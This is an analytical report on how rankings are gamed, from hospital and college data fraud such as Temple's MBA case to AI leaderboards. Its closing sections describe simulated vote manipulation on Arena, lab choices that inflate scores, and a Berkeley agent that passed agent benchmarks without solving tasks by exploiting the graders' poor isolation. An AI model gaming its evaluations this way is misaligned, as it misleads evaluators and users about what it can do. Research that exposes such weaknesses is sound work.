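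Shahian et al. (2007) compared two sources of data on Massachusetts bypass operations in fiscal year 2003: a clinical registry that had passed an audit and the hospitals' billing data. The comparison showed that a report card can go badly wrong without any cheating.

| | Audited registry | Billing data |
|---|---|---|
| Operations counted as bypass alone | 4,440 | 5,657 |
| Patients who died in hospital | 2.05% | 2.88% |

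The billing data contained 27% more operations than the registry, mainly because it included bypasses combined with other procedures. These combined operations are usually riskier, which helps explain the higher death rate in that data. The gap was widest at the busier programmes. One hospital was a statistical outlier in the billing data but not in the registry, so a report card based on billing data would have singled it out largely because of how clerks coded its operations.

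Even among patients who appeared in both sources, the death rates were 2.21% and 2.03%, because the sources defined a death after surgery differently. One hospital was an outlier under ordinary logistic regression but not under a hierarchical model, which pulls uncertain results toward the average. An audit can make the data accurate, but someone still has to decide which hospitals to classify as bad.

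### Infections that hospitals did not report

Hospitals also report how many patients catch certain infections in their care, including bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes placed in large veins. A hospital can lower its count by leaving infections out, and an auditor who checks only the reported infections won't find the missing ones. Outside reviewers therefore start from the laboratory's list of positive blood cultures, pull those patients' charts and decide for themselves which cases qualify.

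A hospital can also leave out infections by mistake, since the definition takes practice to apply, but the omission still misleads patients comparing hospitals.

The federal programme is badly suited to finding manipulation because it mostly checks a random sample of hospitals instead of those whose data look odd. Hospitals can also report fewer infections by ordering fewer blood cultures, which federal officials warned them against in 2015. No chart review will catch this, because reviewers start from a positive result and an untested patient has none.

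### What universities had to prove

U.S. News asks academic officials to verify the figures that their colleges submit. This costs the magazine almost nothing, and an official who has to sign may ask the data office to check its work again. But officials can unknowingly approve errors, or sign figures they know are false. Columbia reported incorrect class sizes under this system until Thaddeus checked them.

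Law schools face closer checks. Their accreditor, the American Bar Association, requires evidence for each graduate's reported job and has had outside reviewers examine files at a sample of schools. Early reviews found more incomplete records than invented jobs. A file can prove that a graduate was working on the day of the count, but a temporary job paid for by the school would pass if it was correctly categorized. Entrance scores have a more reliable source. Since 2012, the council that runs the law school admission test has certified new students' scores from its own records, which schools can't alter.

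Business schools' careers offices have agreed on common standards for reporting MBA graduates' jobs and pay. Shared definitions make it harder to relabel graduates, but schools still have some room to do so because the employment rate usually covers only graduates who are looking for work. If 80 of 100 graduates have jobs and a school decides that ten of the others aren't looking, its rate rises from 80% to 89%. The standards also cover only employment. An audit of graduates' jobs would not have caught Temple's business school telling U.S. News that all its new online MBA students had submitted admission test scores, when only about a fifth had.

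| Check | What the figures are compared with | Who pays | Who gets checked | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home staffing | Payroll records | Federal government | Homes with odd figures | One star for staffing |
| Schizophrenia diagnoses | Medical records | Federal government | Homes with many new diagnoses | One star for quality measures for six months |
| New York heart surgery | Charts and other state data | State, plus hospital staff time | A sample, and hospitals with unusual figures | Hospital corrects its data |
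| Hospital infections | Laboratory results and charts | Federal government | Mostly a random sample | Lower Medicare payments |
| U.S. News sign-off | Nothing outside the college | College | Every college that submits data | No automatic penalty |
| Law graduates' jobs | Files on each graduate | Bar association and schools | A sample of schools | Correction or accreditation trouble |
| MBA employment standards | Agreed definitions | Business school | Schools that take part | School can't say it complies |

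Auditing institutions with strange figures is a good way for regulators to catch offenders, but the failure rate among those institutions is weak evidence about the rest. Regulators need a random sample to estimate how common false reporting is. The 2026 staffing audit is valuable because it used one, even though it can't separate lies from mistakes.

### How the major cases came to light

Routine audits exposed few of the best-known cases.

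| Case | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's figures | Outside analyst | A professor without access to the internal data rebuilt them from public records |
| Clemson's methods | Insider | The former head of the data office described them at a conference |
| Emory's entrance scores, 2012 | Insider | A new admissions dean noticed discrepancies |
| University of Illinois law school's entrance scores, 2011 | Insider | Someone tipped off the university's ethics office |
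| Temple's business school, 2018 | Insider | The school reported an error, and an outside law firm then investigated |
| King Abdulaziz University's contracts | Journalist | Researchers who had received offers talked to Science |
| Newark's transplant programme | Journalist and insider | ProPublica obtained recordings of staff meetings |
| Rising illness in New York's surgical data | Statistical anomaly | Researchers compared recorded risk factors across years |
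| English ambulance times | Audit and statistical anomaly | Response times piled up just under the limit, and inspectors found altered records |
| Nursing home staffing | New data source | Journalists and researchers compared payroll records with the old reports |
| Nursing home diagnoses | Journalist | The New York Times investigated, and federal audits followed |

This list favours dramatic stories, because a routine correction after an audit rarely makes the news. Still, different ways of detecting false data produce different kinds of evidence. A search for statistical anomalies can cover every institution at once but seldom shows what anyone intended. Insiders can show intent, but only where they work and are willing to talk. At Temple, investigators needed access to staff and emails to establish that the false figures were deliberate.

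### When would an audit deter?

An institution that expects to lose more from an audit than it gains from a better rank has a reason to report honestly. If $a$ is the probability of an audit, $q$ the probability that the audit detects the false figure and $s$ the cost of the sanction, then

$$\text{expected penalty} = a \times q \times s$$

A nursing home with a normal income of $2.5 million a quarter would gain $150,000 if false staffing figures brought it the 6% increase of a five-star home. If caught, it would spend a quarter as a one-star home, with income 8% below normal instead of 6% above, so the sanction would cost it $350,000. With about 390 audits among 15,600 homes, the audit rate $a$ is 2.5%. I assume that an audit detects the false figures 80% of the time.

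| Policy | $a$ | $q$ | $s$ | Expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits at the 2018–19 rate | 2.5% | 80% | $350,000 | $7,000 | $150,000 |
| Targeting makes an audit ten times as likely for a cheating home | 25% | 80% | $350,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Same targeting, and the penalty lasts a year | 25% | 80% | $1.4 million | $280,000 | $150,000 |

At the 2018–19 audit rate, the gain is about 21 times the expected penalty. Random audits alone would have to reach more than half of all homes every quarter for the expected penalty to match the gain. Better targeting would bring the two much closer with the same number of audits, and a longer penalty would close the remaining gap.

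The calculation probably overstates both the gain and the sanction, because extra residents cost money to look after and families don't move their relatives every time a rating changes. The one-star staffing ratings of July 2018 lowered the overall rating of only about half the homes that received them. The calculation also treats the home as a single decision-maker, but the owner may keep the extra income while the manager who submitted the figures may lose their job. A much smaller risk could therefore deter the manager.

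For colleges in the U.S. News ranking, $a$ is close to zero, so the expected penalty from an audit is tiny even if the sanction is very large. Their main risk is that an employee reveals the false data, or that someone patient checks the figures against old web pages.

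## Which rule changes and penalties reduced gaming?

At Temple University's business school in Philadelphia, staff revealed the false rankings data, and the former dean went to prison. Most penalties for misreporting to a ranking have been much milder, such as a fine or removal from the list for a few months. Rankers have also dropped measures that institutions were gaming, and some institutions have refused to take part. Researchers have measured what happened next in only a few of these cases.

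### Temple's online MBA

Moshe Porat was dean of Temple's Fox School of Business from 1996 to 2018. A committee reviewed the figures the school sent to U.S. News until around mid-2013, when Porat stopped using it. One employee, Marjorie O'Neill, took over the job and reported directly to him. By 2014, Porat, O'Neill and a statistics professor, Isaac Gottlieb, had worked out the U.S. News formula and were using false data to exploit it, according to Judge Chung's appeals court opinion in *United States v. Moshe Porat* (2023).

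For the last ranking before the scheme collapsed, the school reported that all 255 new students in its online MBA had submitted scores from the GMAT, an entrance exam. Poets&Quants (2018) reported that only 50 had. The law firm Jones Day, which Temple hired to investigate, described other methods in Temple University's *Findings and Recommendations from Jones Day Investigation into Rankings Information*. The school rounded some students' undergraduate grades up to the next tenth of a point, so 3.22 became 3.30. It also counted "academic coaches" as instructors, which made classes look smaller. It averaged debt over all graduates, although U.S. News had asked only about those who borrowed. Jones Day called the class-size answer a questionable reading of the survey and could not tell whether the school had misstated the debt figure deliberately.

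The online MBA rose from 9th place in 2014 to 1st in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The school also sent false data for its part-time MBA, which climbed from 53rd to 7th. Enrolment in the two programmes grew from 221 to 530, and the government estimated that the additional students paid nearly $40 million in tuition.

U.S. News nearly caught the fraud in November 2016, when it asked how all 198 new students could have submitted GMAT scores if the school's own website offered waivers. An employee replied without really answering. U.S. News didn't insist on seeing the scores, and it ranked the programme first again. The following September, staff raised concerns about the next set of figures, but the school submitted them uncorrected. In January 2018, an article about the school's latest first place mentioned the 100% figure, which other administrators knew was false. Porat held a celebratory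 toast despite their warnings. The administrators reported the error to U.S. News, which took the programme off the list two weeks later.

Temple dismissed Porat that July. Jones Day had concluded that the employee in charge of the surveys knowingly misreported data, but it did not establish whether anyone had told her to. Porat denied telling her to. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*). O'Neill and Gottlieb got probation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Porat left prison in August 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in June 2025 (Poets&Quants, 2025).

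Porat mainly argued that the students had paid for an education and received one. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and he said a ranking is neither. The appeals court replied that the scheme was aimed at tuition money, and that a jury could find that students were paying for a degree from a highly ranked school. Former students had testified that they were. Porat had also compared a Temple diploma to a share of stock and posed with students in front of a banner reading "YOUR STOCK IS SOARING". The conviction therefore depended on how the school used its rank to attract students, as well as on the false figures. Prosecutors would have a harder case against a college that misreported its data but hardly advertised its ranking.

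The university paid much more than its dean. *MBA Ranking Scandal Costs Temple At Least $17 Million* (Byrne, 2020) lists $4 million for former online students, nearly $1.5 million for students in other programmes, $250,000 in scholarships and a $700,000 federal fine. Lawyers, auditors and extra staff cost at least another $17 million. If none of these sums overlap, they total about $23 million, well below the extra tuition. An expert quoted by Higher Ed Dive thought the federal fine alone was not much of a deterrent.

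But the school also lost the students it had gained. By 2019–20 the two programmes had 223 students, almost exactly as many as in 2014–15. Some of the extra tuition had also gone toward teaching the additional students. The fraud may well have lost Temple money overall, and most of the damage came from exposure, not the fines.

### Did other schools stop misreporting?

Nobody has measured whether other schools became more honest after the Temple case, but more cases came to light. In July 2019, U.S. News removed the University of California, Berkeley and four other colleges from its list, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *UC-Berkeley Booted From US News Ranking*. The University of Southern California's education school later admitted that administrators had left information out of its submissions since at least 2013, according to TaxProf Blog (2023). Columbia's figures were discredited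 in 2022.

That doesn't show that the prosecution failed to deter anyone. Most of the wrong figures dated from before Porat's conviction, and some were probably honest mistakes. Publicity about Temple may also have led schools to check their own data, which would uncover more errors even if fewer people were lying.

In 2012, the accrediting council of the American Bar Association (ABA) fined the University of Illinois law school $250,000 for publishing false admissions data in six of the previous ten years. It also publicly censured the school and made it hire a compliance monitor for two years, according to ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Is Publicly Censured by the ABA*. The school accepted every penalty except the fine, which it considered disproportionate. Above the Law's *University of Illinois Law School Fined and Censured For Inflated LSAT Scandal* (2012) doubted that the penalties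 would deter other schools.

The fine's effect can't be isolated, because the body that runs the law school admission test began certifying entrants' scores the same year. Certification works even on schools that don't fear a fine, as payroll records do for nursing homes. The council also criticised Illinois for giving sole authority over admissions to someone who stood to gain from meeting the school's targets. Temple had made a similar mistake with its rankings surveys. Requiring a second person to check the figures takes little extra work.

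U.S. News's usual penalty, removal from the list, is weak. Higher Ed Dive pointed out that when U.S. News removed ten institutions in July 2022, the next edition was due in September. A college with inflated figures in the previous September's edition had already held its rank for ten months and would lose it for two. Berkeley returned in the next edition at 22nd, the same rank as before.

The penalty also depends on how much the error affected a college's rank, not on whether it was deliberate. In 2012, George Washington University said it had overstated its figures by accident, while Emory University and Claremont McKenna College said theirs had been inflated on purpose. The GW Hatchet reported that U.S. News removed only George Washington from its rankings, because only its rank would have fallen with the correct data. *U.S. News Says Cases of Misreported Data Aren't Part of Trend* (Adams,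 2013) reports that Robert Morse of U.S. News denied that these cases and one at Tulane University reflected a trend.

This rule discourages colleges from reporting their own errors, because a college that does so may lose a rank it would probably have kept by staying quiet. U.S. News says that fewer than 0.1% of the 11,500 schools and programmes it ranks, or fewer than 12, flag misreported data in a typical year. This low number is poor evidence of honesty, because there is so little checking and schools can be penalised for reporting errors.

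### Dropping the measures that colleges gamed

In May 2023, U.S. News & World Report (2023) announced that its college ranking would no longer count class size, faculty degrees, alumni giving or students' high school class rank. Together these had made up 16% of the score, including 8% for class size, according to BestColleges' *U.S. News Adjusts Rankings Methodology, Emphasizes Diversity*. A college could no longer raise its rank by capping classes at 19 students or asking every graduate for $5. U.S. News said it had removed measures that not all colleges or the federal government reported, and did not give gaming as a reason.

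The University of Chicago had long capped its core classes at 19, and in 2008 a dean cited the cap as an example of how the university had tried to improve its rank. When class size dropped out of the formula, Chicago fell from 6th to 12th, The Chicago Maroon (2023) reported. The university said it remained committed to small classes, but a statement made the week its rank fell is weak evidence of how it later spent its money. If it has kept the cap, the cap presumably has some value to teachers and students. Two years later, Chicago was back in 6th place, and the formula still excluded class size.

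Under the new formula, public universities in Texas rose by an average of 35 places and private ones fell by about 14, according to SMU (2023), a private university in Dallas with a stake in the result. SMU called the discarded measures important signs of academic quality. It is right that small classes and well-qualified teachers can matter, so dropping these measures removed some real information from the rankings as well as the incentive to game them.

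Some of the weight went to the student-to-faculty ratio, which colleges can also influence. It rose from 1% of the score to 3%, according to BestColleges' *U.S. News 2024 Rankings Reveal Few Surprises*. The ratio is easy to change on paper, because it depends on which teachers and students a college counts. In July 2022, a few months after Thaddeus published his findings on Columbia, the University of Pennsylvania revised its ratio from 6:1 to 7:1. It had begun to separate out faculty who teach only graduate students, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) reported. Even so, colleges have less to gain from this kind of adjustment than before, because class size and the ratio together used to make up 9% of the score, and the ratio now makes up 3%.

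No published study seems to have checked whether colleges changed their class sizes after 2023. The check would be fairly easy, since most leading universities still publish how many of their classes have 10 to 19 students and how many have 20 to 29. If the caps existed mainly for the ranking, the number of classes with 10 to 19 students should have fallen.

### The law schools' boycott and the new formula

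Yale's law school, then ranked first, withdrew from the U.S. News ranking on November 16, 2022. It complained that the ranking's weight on entrance scores and grades put schools under "tremendous pressure" to overlook promising applicants (BestColleges, *Here Are the Colleges That Have Dropped Out of U.S. News Rankings*, 2023). Harvard left the same day, and dozens of other law schools followed.

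Within two months U.S. News had promised law deans a new formula. The formula cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and that of entrance scores and grades from about 20% to 9%, and it raised the weight of graduates' employment to a third of the score. Schools now had less reason to chase applicants with high test scores, or to spend scholarship money on them instead of on poorer students. Nobody seems to have established whether schools changed their admissions.

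U.S. News also agreed to give full credit for long-term, full-time jobs that a law school funds itself, as Yale and others had wanted. A school with 200 graduates can now raise its employment rate by five points by funding ten one-year fellowships. Many of these are good jobs, but the change increased the reward for hiring one's own graduates just as employment became the largest part of the score. The few weeks of admissions office work that schools once used to raise their rates would not qualify, so gaming the measure this way at least costs more than it did.

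Morse told law schools in January 2023 that he settled on a mathematical model only after receiving their data, according to Yale professor Ian Ayres in a Wall Street Journal piece quoted by TaxProf Blog. Schools can't tune their figures to weights that haven't been chosen yet. But a ranker who chooses the weights after seeing the data can also choose the winners, and outsiders can't rule that out.

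### Heart patients in shock and the transplant threshold

In 2006, New York stopped counting heart patients in shock. The evidence that this helped is some of the best for any change to what counts. James McCabe and colleagues reported in JAMA Cardiology in 2016 that, after the change, angioplasty for heart attack patients in shock increased faster in New York than in comparison states, and their death rate fell faster. Doctors had apparently been turning away some patients whom treatment could have saved.

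The exclusion let hospitals keep a likely death out of their results by recording the patient as being in shock, much as nursing homes could keep sedated residents out of theirs by recording a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Defining shock strictly and checking patients' charts can limit this, but a cautious doctor still has a reason to refuse a very sick patient who falls just short of the definition.

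Transplant programmes faced a harsher rule. From 2007, Medicare could withdraw its approval from a programme if too many recipients died or lost the new organ within a year. One of the conditions was a ratio of actual to expected failures above 1.5, which a programme with ten expected failures would meet at 16. Jesse Schold and colleagues reported in 2013 that kidney programmes with a low rating later did about 22 fewer transplants on average, while other programmes did about eight more. The drop may have happened because patients and insurers went elsewhere, or because surgeons became more reluctant to accept risky patients and imperfect organs.

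Medicare raised the ratio to 1.85 in 2016 and abolished the requirement in September 2019, days before ProPublica reported on Darryl Young's treatment in Newark. One of its reasons was that programmes had been avoiding some transplants to protect their results. The share of recovered kidneys that nobody transplanted then rose from about a fifth in 2019 to over a quarter in 2022, although it should have fallen if the threshold had been the main obstacle. The rise doesn't show that abolishing the threshold was a mistake, because the pandemic, new rules for distributing kidneys and a growing supply from older donors could all have contributed. Programmes also still had scores to protect, because the national transplant network continued to review their survival rates and the public could still look them up.

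### Clarivate's exclusions

Before adding anyone to its list of highly cited researchers, Clarivate looks for signs of manipulation, including implausibly high output, heavy self-citation, retracted papers and groups of authors who mostly cite one another. It excluded about 500 people in 2022, over 1,000 in 2023 and over 2,000 in 2024, when the final list had about 6,600 names. In 2023 it also stopped listing mathematicians, because mathematics papers get so few citations that a small group can push its members onto the list.

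When Clarivate excludes a researcher, the researcher loses a title and the university loses a point in the ranking, a more direct penalty than most that colleges face. But the rising number of exclusions could mean stricter screening, more manipulation or both. The screening targets suspicious citations, so it would not catch a respected scientist with a genuine record who accepts money to name a different employer. Saudi Arabia's count fell after publicity about those payments, and Clarivate's screening explains little of the drop.

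### Leaving the rankings

Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data to U.S. News in the mid-1990s. According to Reed, U.S. News filled the gaps with very low values, and the college dropped to the bottom quarter of its category. In 2019, Reed students rebuilt the U.S. News formula and estimated that Reed should have ranked 38th among liberal arts colleges instead of 90th.

Few colleges have followed Reed, even after Columbia withdrew in 2023. ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes* reports that 79% of ranked colleges returned their data in 2025, slightly more than the year before, including 99 of the top 100 national universities. Higher Ed Dive explains that the college list is the most prominent of its kind, so undergraduate colleges have more to lose from a drop in rank than law or medical schools do.

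Leaving a ranking has little effect when the ranker can get the data elsewhere. The ABA publishes each law school's employment and bar exam results, so U.S. News could still rank Yale, and placed it joint first in the next edition. Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, stopped cooperating in 2023, but U.S. News could still score its hospitals from Medicare records and a survey of doctors. TIME (2026) launched a college ranking in August that draws all its indicators from two federal databases, so it doesn't need colleges to send it data.

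Public data isn't always independent, though, because colleges themselves report most of the figures in the federal databases, including Columbia's disputed figure for spending on instruction. A college that leaves a ranking can no longer send it false figures, but it still has a reason to make the figures it reports to the federal government look better.

Withdrawing from a ranking works better when the ranker needs data that only the institution has. Medical schools' entrance scores and grades, unlike law schools' results, are not freely available. After Harvard and many other medical schools stopped supplying data in 2023, U.S. News dropped numbered ranks for medical schools in 2024. It sorted those that still took part into four tiers and left the rest unranked.

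Global rankings also differ in whether they need universities to supply data. Times Higher Education asks universities for figures on staff, students and income, so Utrecht University disappeared from its table after refusing to supply them in 2023. The University of Zurich withdrew in 2024, and Sorbonne University announced in September 2025 that it would leave from 2026. The Shanghai ranking uses prizes, publications and citations, so it can keep ranking all three without their cooperation.

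The law schools did get a new formula, so withdrawing can put pressure on a ranker even when the schools stay on the list. U.S. News made another concession in 2023, when it stopped numbering the hospitals on its national honour roll and listed them alphabetically. Luca and Smith found that college ranks had no effect in alphabetical lists, which suggests that hospitals on the roll now have less to gain from overtaking one another. Hospitals just below the cutoff still have a strong incentive to get in.

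| Response | What happened afterwards | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution and settlements at Temple | The school lost its rank and its extra students; nobody measured misreporting elsewhere | Strong for Temple, none for deterrence |
| Fine on Illinois's law school | Certified test scores arrived in the same year | Too entangled to judge |
| Removal from the U.S. News list | Most colleges could return at the next edition, and new cases appeared | Weak, but suggests little deterrence |
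| Dropping class size and faculty degrees | The reward ended, and some weight moved to the student-to-faculty ratio | Strong on the reward, none on behaviour |
| New law school formula | Entrance scores count for less and school-funded jobs for more | Strong on the reward, none on behaviour |
| Excluding heart patients in shock | Treatment increased but stayed below the level in states without reports | Moderate, with comparison states |
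| Ending the transplant threshold | A larger share of kidneys went unused, for several possible reasons | Weak |
| Clarivate's exclusions | Over 2,000 candidates lost their place in 2024 | Strong on removals, weak on deterrence |
| Leaving a ranking | Rankers with public data carried on; others dropped the institution | Strong on who gets ranked, weak on gaming |

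## How do AI leaderboards produce a rank, and where can a rank be influenced?

The operators of the best-known AI leaderboards run the tests or collect the votes themselves, so a lab can't send them false figures as Columbia and Temple did with U.S. News. But a lab makes many choices that affect its score before testing or voting begins, and on some leaderboards outsiders can influence the result too.

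### Automatic scoring

The simplest design is a benchmark that a computer marks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model 66 tasks to carry out by typing commands into a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. Tests then check the result, and the attempt passes or fails. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model three attempts at each task and uses the share that pass as the score, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

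That score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but 66 tasks is a small sample. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had the best result in late October 2026, at 67%. At that level the typical sampling error is between three and six percentage points, depending on how consistently the model passes or fails the same task. A two-point lead over another model may be due to chance in which tasks were chosen.

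### A composite index

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into a composite score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on October 27 with these components:

| Component | What it tests | Weight | Tasks or questions | Private questions or answers | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 91 | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
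| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | 5% | 657 | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 100 | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | 132 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a terminal | 10% | 66 | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | 70 | No | GPT-6 Astra |
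| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | 3,000 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 10% | 1,000 | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Artificial Analysis runs the models itself, even on tests that other organisations built. Some of the marking is less mechanical than Terminal-Bench's. On FrontierCode, for example, another AI model helps judge whether the software's maintainers would accept the change that the tested model made.

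Components with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index. A lab can't easily train on questions it has never seen. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already doubled the private share to 40%, with the stated aim of making gaming harder. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, because the best models had little room left to improve on it.

The weights in the Artificial Analysis index are as much an editorial choice as those at U.S. News. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, 12 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model. (Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weights model, although Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's.) In the previous version, the best open-weights model was three points behind the leader. Opus scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and Kimi 37%, but Kimi led on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Artificial Analysis had moved HLE-Diamond's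 10% weight to Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap would have shrunk by at least three points with no change to either model.

### Votes between anonymous answers

On Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a preference leaderboard, users type any request and vote between two anonymous answers. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If A has strength $a$ and B has strength $b$, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is

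$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena then converts them to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 50-point lead for model A over model B corresponds to a difference in strength of $a - b = 50 \times \ln(10)/400 \approx 0.29$. Since $e^{0.29}$ is about 1.33, A's chance of winning is 1.33/2.33, or 57%, and users would prefer the lower-ranked model's answer the other 43% of the time.

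Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says a model will be listed only after it has at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way, so many neighbouring models are effectively tied. LMArena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. It used to publish only the best place, which favoured new models because they had few votes and therefore wide margins.

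Arena also corrects for some of its voters' habits. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters favoured the answer on the left in one type of comparison, and that Arena adjusted the calculation to remove the advantage. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically odd. The public ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, can adjust for the style of an answer so that a model gains less from pleasing formatting. These corrections don't show whether a voter noticed a factual error. In June 2026, Arena added a separate leaderboard for AI agents that also uses signs of success or failure in the session, such as whether the user downloaded the files an agent made.

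### Why a rank depends on the other models

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength score, but how well a model does can depend on its opponent, so adding a third model can change the order of the first two. Suppose users cast 100 votes on each pair of models A, B and C. B beats A by 52 to 48, A beats C by 80 to 20, and B beats C by 60 to 40. If the leaderboard lists only A and B, B is first. Once C is added, A has won 128 of its 200 comparisons and B has won 112. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, so A moves into first place even though users prefer B in direct comparisons with A.

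This also happens with real votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models and found that including or excluding one family of models could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random also reordered the list, so part of that movement was noise, but for some families the effect was larger than random removal could produce. Arena sometimes retires older models for ordinary reasons, such as when the same lab releases a newer version, so an honest change to the list can also reorder the remaining models.

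First place can be even more fragile. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that in a set of 57,477 votes from Arena, reversing three votes chosen for their influence, or deleting five, changed the top model.

This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the leaders must have been almost tied and the researchers deliberately chose the most influential votes. Random changes barely moved the ranking as a whole. The same method could change the top of a basketball ranking by reversing 15 of nearly 110,000 results. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be clear of the margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average, and some rankings did not change. The finding is a good reason to ignore a tiny lead, but it is much weaker evidence against a lead of 50 points.

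### The choices a lab makes

A lab can affect its score as early as training. Copies of a public benchmark may end up in the training data, either deliberately or because nobody filtered them out. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, warns that training on the exact questions or similar ones could inflate a model's results. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, but a lab can still train on the same kind of task. A lab can also learn what voters on Arena like, because the operator shares conversation data with labs that test unreleased models there. That may make the assistant better for everyone, or only for the people who use Arena.

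The lab then decides which version of the model to enter. Arena lets labs test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised this practice for letting a few labs keep their best score. If a lab later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. To have a score listed at a model's early release on Arena, the lab must also confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model.

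A model's results can depend on the instructions and tools it is given. Arena lets the lab choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. Epoch AI cautions that small changes in prompts or settings can sometimes alter results considerably. For tasks that require tools, the harness also matters, and Arena's coding leaderboard labels some OpenAI entries with the name of the harness they ran in. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness for several of its tests, so labs can't choose the harness for those. A shared harness makes the comparison more even, but it may suit some models better than others and may understate what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

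A model's score depends heavily on its computing budget. On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, which cost $10.04. Its low-effort score was one point below what Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis prints the effort level next to the score, and Arena includes it in many models' names, so readers can check which settings were compared. A company that chooses the top model but runs it at low effort to save money will get much weaker performance than the ranking suggests.

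Finally, the lab decides what to advertise. Six models led at least one of the index's nine tests, so each could truthfully have been described as the best at something. A lab that publishes its own results can also leave out the benchmarks on which its model did badly. It has less control over a leaderboard that tests every lab's models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the lab can't stop the test or hold back the score, but it can withdraw an unreleased model.

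Most of these choices are legitimate, since somebody has to set a prompt and an effort level. A choice is gaming only if it raises the score without improving the product.

### Votes, copies and prompts

On a preference leaderboard, someone could also try to change the votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated three ways of doing this on the public Arena data, without changing the live ranking.

The first was dishonest voting, in which a manipulator who wants to promote one model can also vote against its rivals in comparisons where that model doesn't appear, much as Clemson's president could mark down other universities in the reputation survey. With up to 10,000 extra votes, about a tenth of the total, this strategy moved models up by as many as 20 places, or 15 in a simpler version. A rise of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

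They also entered up to ten copies of another model, chosen because it made the favoured model look better. This exploits the weakness shown in the example of A, B and C. It raised one model from 19th to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

In the third simulation, the researchers added honest votes, but only on prompts in the language the favoured model handled best compared with its rivals. One model, Reka Core, rose from 33rd to 18th with extra votes on Hungarian prompts. This resembles a surgeon choosing easy patients, because each result is genuine but the mix of cases is skewed. Selecting prompts is also harder to police than dishonest voting, because a filter for strange votes would find nothing wrong with any single vote.

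Adding copies and selected prompts together moved one model up 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were generally the easiest to move, because a small gain in score took them past several.

Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their data set is small compared with Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so a rise that took 2,000 votes in their data might take about 100,000 on the main leaderboard. Some of Arena's specialised leaderboards, including those for code and search, are closer in size to their data set. Their main voting results also assume that the manipulator can identify the anonymous models, which is possible but not always reliable. Because they added the votes directly to the data,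 the votes didn't have to get past Arena's filters. The study is good evidence that the ranking method has these weaknesses, but it doesn't show that any lab has exploited them. Other ways of combining votes could reduce some of the largest jumps.

### Passing without solving the task

Automatic scoring avoids voters but needs sound tests. These are difficult to design for agent benchmarks, in which a model works inside a computer system for many steps instead of just giving an answer. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight agent benchmarks. It scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. The researchers blamed poor isolation between the agent and the system judging it.

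The Berkeley agent was built to cheat, so its scores don't show how much of an ordinary model's score comes from cheating. A sudden 100% would also attract attention, but a model that took a shortcut on one task in 20 would be much harder to notice and could gain five points, enough to change its rank on many leaderboards.

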